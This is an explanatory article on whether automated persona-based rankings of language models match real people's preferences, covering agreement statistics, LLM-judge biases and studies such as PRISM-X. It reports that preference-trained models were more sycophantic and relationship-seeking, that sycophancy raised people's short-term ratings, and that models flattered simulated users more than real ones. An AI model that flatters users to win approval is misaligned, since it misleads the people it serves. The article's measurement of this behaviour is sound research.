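# Do automated persona-based rankings of language models match what people prefer on their own inputs?

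## What the two kinds of evaluation are, and how their agreement is measured

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a great deal of text, that answers requests written in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. New versions come out often, so people who build on these models or train new ones regularly need to compare the quality of their answers. Answers to arithmetic or coding problems can often be checked against an answer key. Most other requests, such as those for advice, a summary of a long document or a difficult email, have no answer key, so evaluators usually rely on preferences. They collect many judgments about which of two answers to the same request is better, then turn the wins and losses into a ranking.

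Human evaluation is slow and costs money, so developers have automated it by having one model stand in for the users and another pick the better responses. This can produce a ranking of a dozen models overnight. Whether people asking their own questions would produce the same ranking is much less clear. Researchers have tested this in several settings with mixed results, and interpreting those results requires care about what each study compared and which statistic it used.

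### A model-preference sweep

A model-preference sweep automatically compares several models over a fixed grid of prompts and personas and ranks them by how often their answers win. A persona is a written description of a real or invented user, given to a model so that it will write or judge as that user would. It can be as short as "I am a woman. I have 2 kids" or as long as several pages of survey answers.

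Suppose a developer wants to rank six models. The developer writes 20 personas and takes 50 prompts, either from an existing benchmark or newly generated by a model, and often has a model rewrite each prompt in each persona's voice. This gives 1,000 requests, and all six models answer each one. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to score answers or choose the better of two, then reads a request, the persona and a pair of answers, and picks a winner. Six models make 15 pairs, so there are 15,000 comparisons. A careful developer runs each comparison twice with the answers swapped, because LLM judges show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. A formula turns the 30,000 verdicts into one score per model. Comparing each model only with a single, separate reference model reduces the number of verdicts to 12,000.

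Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, divide automatic ranking into four parts: the set of inputs, the judging model, the type of verdict (a score for one answer, or a choice between two) and the method for combining the verdicts. Persona-based rankings also specify which user the judge is judging for. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), for example, uses a novice and an advanced developer as personas, rewrites coding problems for each, and has a judge pick the answer that suits that persona better. Some persona-based evaluations also use a simulated user, a model that writes the user's side of a whole conversation.

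### A naturalistic human evaluation

The steps differ when people use the models much as they normally would. The developer still picks the six models, but nobody writes personas or prompts. The users are people who sign up or whom the researchers recruit, so their differences in age, expertise and patience are real. Each person brings their own input, such as a question they want answered or a spreadsheet they need to understand. These inputs tend to leave out context that a prompt writer would include.

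The models answer, and the person reads the answers and may ask again. Any follow-up depends on what each model said first, so from the second message on, two models no longer receive the same input. At the end the person says which model they preferred, and these preferences can be turned into a ranking with exactly the same formula as in the sweep. The best-known source of such votes is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a question, see two anonymous answers and vote. In *PRISM-X* (2026), which is more controlled, each participant ranked and rated four models in four domains.

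The person who asked a question knows what they wanted, including what they never typed, and no outside reader of the transcript has that knowledge. But they may also be the person least able to tell whether the answer is correct, which is often why they asked. The human ranking is therefore a standard for preference but a poor one for accuracy.

The two procedures differ in their inputs, judges and populations, and one may use a fixed exchange where the other uses a conversation. Usually all of these differ at once, so we can't tell from a disagreement between the rankings alone which difference caused it. Even when the rankings agree, two errors may have cancelled out.

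### Validity, reliability and the missing population

External validity is the extent to which a result found in one setting holds for other people, inputs and conditions. Reliability is the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, and it is much easier to achieve. An automated evaluation that returns the same ranking every night is reliable, but that ranking may not reflect the preferences of any real population.

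*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates two of the sources of unreliability in an LLM judge. The judge can change its verdict from one run to the next, and it can have a consistent bias, such as a preference for the first answer. Averaging over many runs fixes the first problem but not the second. In the paper's tests, a single judge with its randomness setting at 1.0 agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different judge models agreed with one another 76% of the time, so the choice of judge affected the verdicts more than random variation between runs did.

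External validity also depends on which people and which tasks the results are meant to apply to. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed persona studies from the leading AI and language-processing conferences and found that many never specify this. In 43% of the studies, the target was simply a "general population". Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative, and 60% used wholly constructed settings, unlike the way people normally approach a model. While 44% aimed at personalisation in general, 16% addressed a specific domain such as healthcare. A third of the studies reused an existing persona dataset unchanged.

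These figures, including the 43%, describe persona research as a whole rather than model rankings in particular, because the reviewers searched titles and abstracts for the word "persona", which brings in work on dialogue and social bias as well as evaluation. But a sweep built from the same materials has the same gap. If nobody has said which users the ranking is for, no human study can confirm or contradict it, because a developer who dislikes the result can always object that the study used the wrong people.

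### From votes to a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model is the standard way to turn pairwise results into scores. It gives each model a positive strength and assumes that

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. With strengths of 3, 2 and 1 for models A, B and C, A should beat B 60% of the time, B should beat C 67% of the time, and A should beat C 75% of the time. Fitting means finding the strengths under which the observed votes would have been most probable. Gao and colleagues found that for plain win-or-lose verdicts the resulting order is mostly the same as sorting models by their share of wins. The formula earns its keep when some pairs have met more often than others.

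Representing each model by a single number is a strong assumption. If novices prefer A and experts prefer B, the fitted strengths depend on how many of each took part, and this isn't visible in the output. The top of a ranking can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* presents a method for finding the most influential votes and reports that removing a very small fraction of the votes can reorder the leading models on Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case, since the votes are chosen to change the ranking, but it is a reason not to read much into a disagreement over first place.

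System-level agreement is how closely two overall rankings match. Kendall's tau takes every pair of models, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total. Say people rank four models A, B, C, D and a sweep ranks them B, A, C, D. Of the six pairs, five match and one doesn't, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho works from the distance each model has moved:

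rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

Here A and B have each moved one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The same pair of rankings scores 0.67 on tau and 0.8 on rho, so it is a mistake to compare one study's tau with another's rho. Rho also gives more weight to large drops in rank. If the sweep had put the people's favourite last and left the others in order, tau would be 0 and rho −0.2.

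Both statistics overstate an evaluator's ability when it has only easy distinctions to make. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, point out that adding systems of widely different quality raises the correlation even when the judge can't separate the good ones. If ten models form five closely matched pairs, a judge that orders the pairs perfectly but picks at random within each has an average tau of 40/45, or 0.89. Yet it is useless for the close decisions, which are the ones developers mostly need to make. Gao and colleagues built automatic rankings with a rho above 0.90 against Chatbot Arena, but agreement fell sharply when they tested only models of similar strength, leaving out pairs that the human votes couldn't separate either.

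Item-level agreement is how often two evaluators give the same verdict on the same single comparison. A raw percentage misleads here, because two evaluators who both nearly always say "A" will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa takes chance out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose people choose A in 60% of comparisons, a judge chooses A in 53%, and the two match in 65%. If they chose independently at those rates, they would match with probability 0.60 × 0.53 + 0.40 × 0.47, or about 0.506. Kappa is then (0.65 − 0.506)/(1 − 0.506), or about 0.29, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

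Kappa is also stricter than correlation when the verdicts are scores. A judge that marks everything exactly one point low has a perfect correlation with human scores but might match none of them. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 LLM judges passed a test of correlation with human scores. Only 27 of those 36 also passed a test based on kappa, which used the 0.80 that human raters reached with each other as its benchmark.

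### Why the two levels of agreement come apart

The judge in the kappa example looks weak because it contradicts the human vote about one time in three. Whether it ranks the two models correctly depends on where those errors fall, which the 65% agreement rate doesn't measure.

The first case is a judge whose errors are random. Suppose people prefer A 60% of the time, and the judge matches the human vote on each comparison with probability 0.65, whichever way the vote went. The judge then picks A in 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53% of cases. A still ranks first, but its lead over 50% shrinks from ten points to three. It would take about 1,100 judge verdicts for that lead to reach two standard errors, the usual bar for ruling out luck, compared with about 100 human votes. Judge verdicts are cheap enough that a developer can buy the eleven times as many needed.

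If the judge also picks B in one out of ten cases where it would otherwise have picked A, A's share falls from 53% to 47.7% (0.53 × 0.9), and B leads. This could happen if A writes shorter answers and the judge is biased toward longer ones.

| Who chooses | Share for A | Matches the human vote | Comparisons needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | – | about 100 |
| Judge with random errors | 53% | 65% | about 1,100 |
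| The same judge, one in ten A verdicts turned to B | 47.7% | 62.5% | about 1,900, for the wrong order |

Item-level agreement has dropped by two and a half points, which few people would notice in a results table, but the ranking has reversed. More data makes the wrong order look more certain. At 10,000 comparisons, it is more than four standard errors from a tie.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula for answers that are right or wrong, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that it holds for win rates too. Let h be the share of comparisons in which people prefer A, q1 the judge's accuracy when people prefer A, and q0 its accuracy when they prefer B. The judge's expected share for A is

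(q0 + q1 − 1) × h + (1 − q0)

When both accuracies are 0.65, the equation gives 53%. The extra habit changes them to 0.585 and 0.685, which gives 47.7%. A developer with enough human votes to estimate the two accuracies can solve the equation for the human figure, which here is (0.477 + 0.685 − 1)/0.27 = 0.60. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction.

A judge's accuracy can depend on which model's answers it is grading. On biology questions, Fiedler measured q0 + q1 − 1 for one judge, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a guesser, and got 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. A correction that takes the judge's error rates on one model's answers and applies them to another's can therefore go badly wrong. In Fiedler's biology test, one such correction ranked the weaker model ahead with high confidence. Collecting human labels for every model fixes this but gives up much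 of the saving from using a judge.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested how agreement on single comparisons relates to agreement on rankings, using 48 judges to rank 63 systems and comparing the results with Chatbot Arena's order. The best judge reached a tau of 0.83, and the judges that did best on single comparisons were not always the best at ranking. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) computed both kinds of agreement on the same set of votes and found a median kappa of 0.22, with taus from 0.17 to 0.89. *JuStRank* also found that some judges exaggerated the gaps between models, which random error would not predict. Where people preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, one judge picked it more than 90% of the time. A plausible reason is that a judge consistently applies one taste, while human voters have many. This lets the judge recover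 the human ranking efficiently if its taste is close to the average human one, but otherwise it arrives just as efficiently at a wrong ranking.

### How much agreement is possible

People don't always agree with themselves, which limits how well anything can agree with them. Human self-consistency is how well a person's repeated judgements of the same things match each other. Researchers use it as a ceiling for any imitator, although a perfect model of someone's leanings can exceed it. For example, if a person chooses A with probability 0.9 each time they see a certain pair, they will give the same answer twice 82% of the time, but an imitator that always chooses A will match them 90% of the time.

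Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the version for ratings, in which the square of the best achievable correlation is approximately the correlation between one round of human ratings and a repeat of it. If the two rounds correlate at 0.64, a perfect predictor reaches about 0.80.

The general rule is attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by noise in the things it connects:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

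If a judge's underlying opinion correlates 0.9 with people's, and the reliabilities are 0.9 for the judge and 0.5 for the human ratings, the observed correlation will be about 0.60. The formula has been reasonably accurate where someone has checked it. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of scoring language learners' speech, one rater's fluency scores had a reliability of 0.371 and the consensus of 80 raters had 0.979. The formula predicts a correlation of √(0.371 × 0.979), or 0.60, between a single rater and the consensus, and the measured value was 0.62. A perfect machine could reach 0.99 against that same consensus, so the level of a single human rater was far below the highest possible level. A paper that reports reaching the human ceiling may mean either level.

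More human ratings per item raise the highest correlation a model can reach. For a model that predicts how safe a street looks to pedestrians, *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) puts that limit at 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The model's actual correlation was 0.262. Dividing by the estimated limit of 0.737 raises it only to 0.355, so noise in the human ratings explains only part of the poor result. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), workers' ratings averaged by occupation had an estimated reliability of 0.093, which would limit any correlation to about 0.30. According to the paper, such a limit depends on assumptions about the errors and is not universal. The reliability estimate was also uncertain.

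The correction for attenuation can repair a correlation that noise has weakened, but it can't show whether the human ratings were about the right thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes a case in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 news summaries, written by 16 systems. One LLM judge correlated 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were consistent with one another, so random clicking doesn't explain the gap. Their average coherence rating had a reliability of 0.83, slightly above the experts' 0.79, and each crowdworker's ratings correlated above 0.6 with those of the rest. Correcting for noise therefore leaves the 0.04 at about 0.04. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the article being summarized and showed no detectable difference between the systems, so they could not have been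 used to rank them.

The experts saw one another's first-round scores before rating again and the crowdworkers did not, so the two groups differed in procedure as well as expertise. Narayanan doesn't claim that either group is right. Although this is only one dataset, a statement that a judge "correlates 0.55 with humans" is incomplete without specifying which humans gave the ratings.

### Kang's argument about replacing people with personas

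Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, argues that agreement with people, the test assumed so far for a sweep, is the wrong test when the purpose is benchmarking methods. In method benchmarking, a developer submits something (a prompt, a model, an advertisement), receives a score, revises and submits again. Field experiments on real customers can supply the score, but they take months. Kang asks when a panel of LLM personas can replace the customers without changing the nature of the exercise, and proves that two conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient.

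Under aggregate-only observation, the developer sees only the overall score, not individual votes or the identities of panel members. Under method-blind evaluation, the distribution of the score depends only on what the developer submitted, not on who submitted it or how they made it.

Given both, the developer sees only a submission go in and a somewhat random score come out, and the submission alone fixes the odds of each score. This is true of both the human panel and the persona panel. The two may well return different scores, but so would a panel in New York and a panel in Jakarta. Replacing people with personas therefore has the same form as moving the experiment to another city, since the population changes and the rules don't. Kang concedes that the proof looks almost tautological once the terms are defined, and says it is useful for identifying two things that an auditor can check.

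The conditions can fail in ways that are not visible in the scores. In one of Kang's constructions, two voters judge each submission, and the score records only whether they disagree. Reversing every vote would not change how the scores behave, but it would give a developer who can see the raw votes the opposite hint about what to submit next. Method-blindness fails in a more ordinary way when raters see a label such as "AI-generated" and mark the same text differently because of it.

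This is why, in Kang's view, the correlation between persona scores and human scores can't settle whether one can replace the other. A low correlation doesn't rule out replacement, since panels of New Yorkers and Jakartans may rank the same submissions differently and both still be proper benchmarks. Nor is a high correlation enough, because a persona panel that leaks its individual votes might correlate strongly with people on the ten methods tested, and a developer could still exploit the leak with a new one.

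The argument holds for the question Kang set, but it settles less than the paper's title suggests for someone choosing a model. That person needs to know whether people in Jakarta prefer the same model as people in New York, and correlation with human preferences is the relevant evidence for that. The conditions also allow biased judges. Kang notes that a penalty triggered by the submitted text itself doesn't break method-blindness. By the same reasoning, a judge that favors long answers or prose like its own passes, as long as it reacts to the text and not to a label.

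Kang treats usefulness separately, as a matter of sample size. A valid benchmark can still fail to distinguish two submissions if their scores are too close or too noisy. If their average scores differ by 0.1 and individual persona scores have a standard deviation of 1, Kang's bound requires about 1,200 independent persona evaluations of each to keep the risk of ranking them in the wrong order under 5%. Adding personas gives a more precise estimate of the persona panel's own ranking, including the effect of any taste that the model behind the personas has and people don't share.

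## One experiment run with 530 people and with simulated copies of them

The most direct way to test whether personas share people's preferences is to run the same experiment with real people and with a language model playing each of them. *PRISM-X* comes closest to this. In it, 530 people compared four models using their own prompts, and GPT-4o then simulated each person.

All 530 had taken part in an earlier study, PRISM, in late 2023. In that study, 1,500 people from 75 countries answered a survey about themselves, wrote a few sentences on how they wanted an AI to behave, and rated answers from 21 models. The people who returned in September 2025 were born in 52 countries, but nearly half lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, and about 60% had a university degree. The share who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%. The simulation relied on the descriptions they wrote in 2023.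 Their stated wishes had changed little since then, and 92% agreed that those descriptions still reflected their preferences.

### What the people preferred

The four models were all versions of Llama, an open model from Meta. The base model was the standard small version. The pooled model was the base model trained further on all the PRISM ratings. The individual model was trained on the same ratings, but it also learned a short code for each person, which went in front of that person's prompts and adjusted the answers to fit their past ratings. The prompted model had no extra training but received a written description of the user with each request.

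Each person did four rounds, one for each topic: anything they liked, something important to them, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed an opening prompt, saw four unlabelled answers side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription, up to $10, though they were not charged. The participants were paid volunteers with assigned topics, so the setting was less natural than someone turning to a chatbot with a problem, but they wrote their own prompts and made their own judgements.

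| Model | Chosen on first answer | Rating relative to base | Weekly price relative to base | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 0.31 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 0.30 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – | 0.22 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 0.17 |

The ranking scores come from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. Each language model's score is its estimated probability of being ranked first, so the four scores add up to 1.

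People preferred the two models trained on PRISM ratings to the base model, and preferred the base model alone to the base model with a description of the user in its prompt. This order was the same on all four measures. The top two were nearly tied in the rankings, where the individual model beat the pooled one an estimated 51% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 53%). The finer 0–100 scale did separate them, by 1.5 points.

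Length explains part of this order. Opening answers averaged 355 characters for the two trained models, 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. An extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being someone's first choice. After the researchers adjusted for length, the individual model kept a significant lead over the base model, but the pooled model lost much of its lead. The prompted model's deficit in first choices and rankings was no longer significant.

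GPT-5.4 also graded the models' side of the conversations, from 1 to 10, for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), relationship-seeking (acting as a friend more than a tool) and specificity. The two trained models scored higher on all three, by 0.50, 0.63 and 0.46 points. With length held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a preference rating 2.3 points higher, compared with 1.1 for relationship-seeking and 4.9 for specificity. Multiplying each of these figures by the trained models' lead on that trait gives the rating gain it corresponds to, which is about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. The split is rough because the trained models' answers were also longer, but it suggests that sycophancy helped them noticeably and specificity helped them more. These ratings reflect what people enjoyed over a few minutes. The researchers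 warn that sycophancy and relationship-seeking may do harm over months of use, which their experiment didn't measure.

### What the simulated users preferred

GPT-4o received each participant's demographic details, how they said an AI should behave, and how they described their own values. In the transcript condition, it read the person's four conversations and ranked the models as if it were that person. In the conversation condition, it got the topic instruction but not the transcripts, held its own conversations with the four models for the same number of turns, and then ranked them.

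Both conditions keep the population fixed because each simulated user represents one participant. The transcript condition changes only the judge, while the conversation condition also changes the inputs.

Across 1,855 matched rounds, the simulated ranking scores correlated with the human ones at 0.99 in the transcript condition and 0.98 in the conversation condition. The conversation condition reproduced the human order exactly, while the transcript condition swapped the top two models. In a third version, GPT-4o began with the person's real opening prompt and continued from there. The correlation was 0.95, and the bottom two models were swapped.

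In individual rounds, GPT-4o did far worse. The table compares several rankings with the one that the person gave in the same round.

| Ranking compared with the person's own | Mean tau | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's 0–100 ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's transcripts | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The average human order, applied to everyone | 0.18 | 31% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
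| Another participant's ranking, drawn at random | 0.04 | 26% |
| Random order | 0 | 25% |

The rows for the average human order and for another participant are calculated from the published scores and win probabilities, and the second assumes that two participants share only the average preference. These rows are useful because chance is very easy to beat. Someone who knew nothing about a participant and always answered "individual, pooled, base, prompted" would have a mean tau of 0.18. GPT-4o had a profile of each person, yet it did worse than that in the conversation condition and only slightly better in the transcript condition. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody knows the average human order until they have asked people. GPT-4o did beat another participant's ranking, so it had some information about the individual round.

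Most of the loss in agreement appears when GPT-4o replaces the person as judge. Even when GPT-4o judged the person's own transcripts, tau was only 0.22, so unrealistic prompts can't be the main reason for the low individual agreement. Starting from the real opening prompt left tau at about 0.1. On the topic where people could ask anything, which is the most like ordinary use, tau in the conversation condition was 0.06.

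The human figure of 0.57 compares two judgements that a person made in the same sitting about the same four conversations. That makes it a fair upper limit for the transcript condition, but not for the conversation condition, where GPT-4o judged different conversations. A person who repeated the experiment with new prompts would probably change their ranking too. No participant did this, so we don't know the right upper limit for the conversation condition or how far below it the 0.11 is.

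### Why averages survive when individuals are lost

Position bias cancelled out across many rounds because the researchers shuffled the order each time, so each model was listed first equally often. If position had no effect, the model in any given position would be ranked top in 25% of rounds. People ranked the first model top in 24.1% of rounds and the last in 28.6%. GPT-4o ranked the first model top in 33.8% of rounds and the last in 15.0% in the transcript condition. In the conversation condition, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%, so a model was about six times as likely to win when listed first as when listed last. This bias made individual rankings worse but gave no model an overall advantage. If the models had been listed in a fixed order, the results would largely have reflected their positions.

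Differences between people can cancel out in the same way. Suchecki and Florès (2026) studied this in *Answering the persona, not the person* with 14,000 synthetic survey respondents. Each copied one real respondent to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini received the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. The models then answered 15 questions that the person had also answered, on topics such as trust, immigration and climate change.

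A person's answer has two parts:

answer = what the profile predicts + what is particular to this person

The parts particular to each person average out to roughly zero over thousands of people, so a simulator that produces only the predicted part can get the average right and still be wrong about nearly everyone.

The synthetic respondents came close to doing this. The profiles predicted 19% of the variation in real people's answers, compared with 70% when Gemini answered on their behalf and 73% when GPT-5-mini did.

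This also limits how well any simulator can do from the profile alone. If the profile predicts 19.2% of the variation, the best possible correlation with individuals' answers is about √0.192, or 0.44. A regression that Suchecki and Florès fitted to the human answers reached 0.44, while Gemini reached 0.28 and GPT-5-mini 0.26. The two models' correlations with the estimated typical answer for people with the same profile were much higher, at 0.59 and 0.55.

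The models fell short of 0.44 partly because they relied on the wrong parts of the profile. When a question resembled one of the listed values, that value tended to dominate the answer. For example, on personal responsibility for reducing climate change, caring about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers but 25% for people. Country was the best predictor of people's answers.

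If a few values drive the answers to many questions, those answers start to move together. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns a set of answers contains:

participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction in the answers, after all 15 questions are put on the same scale. The ratio is 15 if the questions are unrelated and 1 if they all rise and fall together. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. A thousand personas can therefore give much less varied answers than a thousand people, even if their profiles are copied faithfully from real people.

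Asking the model the same question again recovers little of the missing variation. GPT-5-mini answered every question three times for 1,000 of the profiles, and its answers varied between runs by only 12% of the variation in people's answers that the profiles don't explain. Shorter profiles made the answers more uniform on average. When the researchers withheld the three most influential items for each question, the share of GPT-5-mini's answers that went to the most common option rose from 45% to 55%. Many sweeps use personas of only a sentence or two, so they may be especially prone to overly uniform answers.

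The simulated averages weren't always accurate either. On a typical question, they differed from the human average by about half a standard deviation. "Quite interested" in politics was the answer for 80% of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with 33% of real people. Some errors that distort a survey average don't affect a ranking, since a simulated user who scores every model ten points too high still puts them in the right order. But if simulated users like something more than real people do, and one model does it more than another, that can distort the ranking.

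These were survey attitudes, not choices between AI answers, so applying the explanation to *PRISM-X* is an inference, but the explanation fits the results well. Suchecki and Florès conclude that synthetic respondents can help with exploration and with comparing broad segments of a population, but cannot stand in for particular people.

More information about a person's actual judgements does help. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 preference judgements from 32 trained annotators, who also explained their decisions aloud afterwards. A language model then received up to eight of an annotator's past judgements, with or without the explanations, before predicting new ones. The best setup was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than a judge that knew nothing about the annotator, and the explanations gave the largest gains. Annotators who often disagreed with the consensus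 were still harder to simulate. The method also needs real judgements from every person it simulates, and the main reason to run a sweep is to avoid collecting them.

### How the simulated conversations differed

When simulated users write their own prompts, the models also have to answer different questions. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o's prompts repeatedly covered general debates such as work–life balance, universal basic income and remote work. Only the human participants raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the United Kingdom. They also asked about events too recent to be in GPT-4o's training data.

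The simulated users resembled one another much more than the people did. The researchers measured the distance in meaning between each pair of users' messages, then compared the human distances with the simulated ones. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the difference was above 0.90 for all four topics. It was largest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied the most. A sweep with hundreds of personas on that topic might well look thorough while testing nearly the same conversation hundreds of times.

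The simulated users also wrote differently from people. GPT-4o had instructions to be casual and use no more than 50 words, but an automated grader gave its messages 2.3 out of 10 for naturalness, compared with 7.3 for people's messages. People wrote in fragments and made mistakes. They also hardly ever flattered the model, scoring 1.2 for sycophancy, compared with 3.4 for the simulated users. The simulated users volunteered more about themselves and often repeated details from their profiles word for word.

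The four models responded to this by giving simulated users answers that were more sycophantic (by 0.41 points), more specific (by 0.85) and more opinionated (by 1.25) than the answers they gave people, but not longer. A better judge can't correct for this, because it would be rating different answers from the ones people would have received.

Real and simulated users also differed in how their conversations developed. With people, a more sycophantic message from the user predicted a more sycophantic reply, which in turn predicted more sycophancy from the user. With simulated users, a more sycophantic message predicted a less sycophantic reply. Similarly, people and models increased each other's relationship-seeking, whereas simulated users were friendly from the start and stayed that way whatever the model did, and the models' relationship-seeking gradually declined. Testing with simulated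 users could therefore miss a model that becomes more and more flattering with real ones, even if the overall ranking is correct.

### Would the agreement hold for close rivals?

A correlation of 0.99 is much weaker evidence of agreement across four models than across forty. If a simulator reproduced the human scores of 0.31, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.17 but swapped the top two, its correlation with the human scores would still be 0.99. A judge that could only tell the two trained models from the other two, and scored them 1, 1, 0 and 0, would reach 0.95. In the experiment, the simulated order matched the human order exactly in the conversation condition (a tau of 1) but not in the transcript condition (0.67), even though the transcript condition had the higher correlation.

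That swap isn't strong evidence against the simulator, because people barely separated the top two models either. A 51% win rate needs about 10,000 comparisons to reach two standard errors from a tie, and the human experiment had about 2,100 rounds. The typical error in the simulated scores was 0.010 to 0.012, roughly the size of the gap between the two models. Much of that error could be sampling noise, since the human scores are uncertain by about 0.01. The experiment is good evidence that simulated users can distinguish a model that scores 0.30 from one that scores 0.22, but it can't show whether they can distinguish 0.31 from 0.30, so it offers little support for a sweep that compares models with similar scores.

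The models may also have differed in ways that made it easy for people and GPT-4o to agree. Both rewarded length, sycophancy and specificity to a similar degree, and the trained models had more of all three. When models are similar in these traits, other preferences matter more. More relationship-seeking multiplied a model's odds of coming first by 1.12 with people, but by about 0.96 when GPT-4o judged its own conversations. The simulator could therefore undervalue the more relationship-seeking of two otherwise similar models.

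GPT-4o is an old model by now, and *PRISM-X* describes its simulation as a common but relatively naive approach, well short of what more advanced methods might achieve. A current model with a better method might match individual people more closely. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini are newer but still lost most of what was particular to each person. However, both are lighter models, and that study didn't have them rank AI answers.

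*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how to spend a limited budget for human feedback when training a model to serve different kinds of people. It includes a small test of four closely matched models, all versions of the same small model that differed only in the preference labels used to train them. Thirteen people ranked the four answers to each of 96 requests by how useful they were and how well they suited an invented persona. The language model DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked the same answers by the same criteria. The human raters were judging for someone else and hadn't written the requests, so this tests only how closely the model's rankings match those of human raters.

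DeepSeek agreed with a human rater about which of two answers was better 53.7% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 48.4% of the time. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the human figure comes from just 20 requests, most of them with two raters, so they don't show that DeepSeek judges as well as a person. On the best of the four answers, human raters matched one another 33.0% of the time and DeepSeek matched them 24.4% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. When people disagree this much, a judge's failure to match one of them is weak evidence about the judge's quality.

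The average rankings are more informative. People gave the four versions mean ranks from 2.30 to 2.75, where 1 is best, and put the version trained with randomly selected labels last. DeepSeek put that version first, with mean ranks from 2.42 to 2.56. The tau between the two orders is 0. If the rankings were random, the difference between two versions' mean ranks would have a standard error of about 0.19 over 96 requests. The 0.45 gap between people's best and worst mean ranks is therefore probably real, while DeepSeek's largest gap, 0.14, could easily be noise. Reversing the order of the answers also changed DeepSeek's winner for 42 of the 96 requests.

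Ding and colleagues then tested DeepSeek on 192 pairs of answers from the training data, which had synthetic preference labels. DeepSeek agreed with the labels 79.2% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 53.7%, because the answers were different and the task was simpler. But a developer who had checked the judge only against synthetic personas would have had good reason to trust it, and no warning that it would give the top rank to the version people liked least.

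## Rewriting benchmark prompts for different personas

In *PRISM-X*, most of the disagreement with people appeared once GPT-4o did the judging. An automated ranking can also go wrong earlier, when a model rewrites the prompts. *From Feelings to Metrics* isolates this step by keeping the judging automated throughout and giving pairs of models the same coding problems in several wordings. It finds that the wording can change which model wins.

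The study is about "vibe-testing", in which people try a new model on a few of their own tasks and judge it by how the answers feel. The researchers surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, 94% of them AI specialists or other technical users. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had used one that felt significantly different from what they expected from its benchmark scores. When asked what they look for in an answer, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their workflow. The sample is small and unusual, but 40 public model comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites showed a similar pattern. People adapt both their prompts and their criteria for a good answer, and the researchers set out to automate both.

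### From a description to a verdict

The procedure has three steps: profile, rewrite and compare. In the first step, a language model turns a short description of a user into a list of preferences about how to ask and what to value in an answer. The researchers wrote four personas: a Beginner Student, an Intermediate Learner, an AI Researcher and an Advanced Developer. Each persona has a weight from 1 to 5 for each of seven answer qualities. The Beginner Student's weights for clarity and sounding human are both 5, while the Advanced Developer's are 3 and 1, and its only 5 is for workflow fit.

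GPT-5.1 then rewrites each benchmark problem in the persona's voice. One original problem is an 18-word request for a Python function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. The Beginner's version is about 180 words long and adds requests for an explanation before each block of code, a recap, a link to survey statistics, small experiments to try and a closing reflection. The Advanced Developer's version is a request for only the code and a brief note on the idea and its efficiency. For comparison, the researchers made neutral paraphrases, which change the wording but add nothing about the user.

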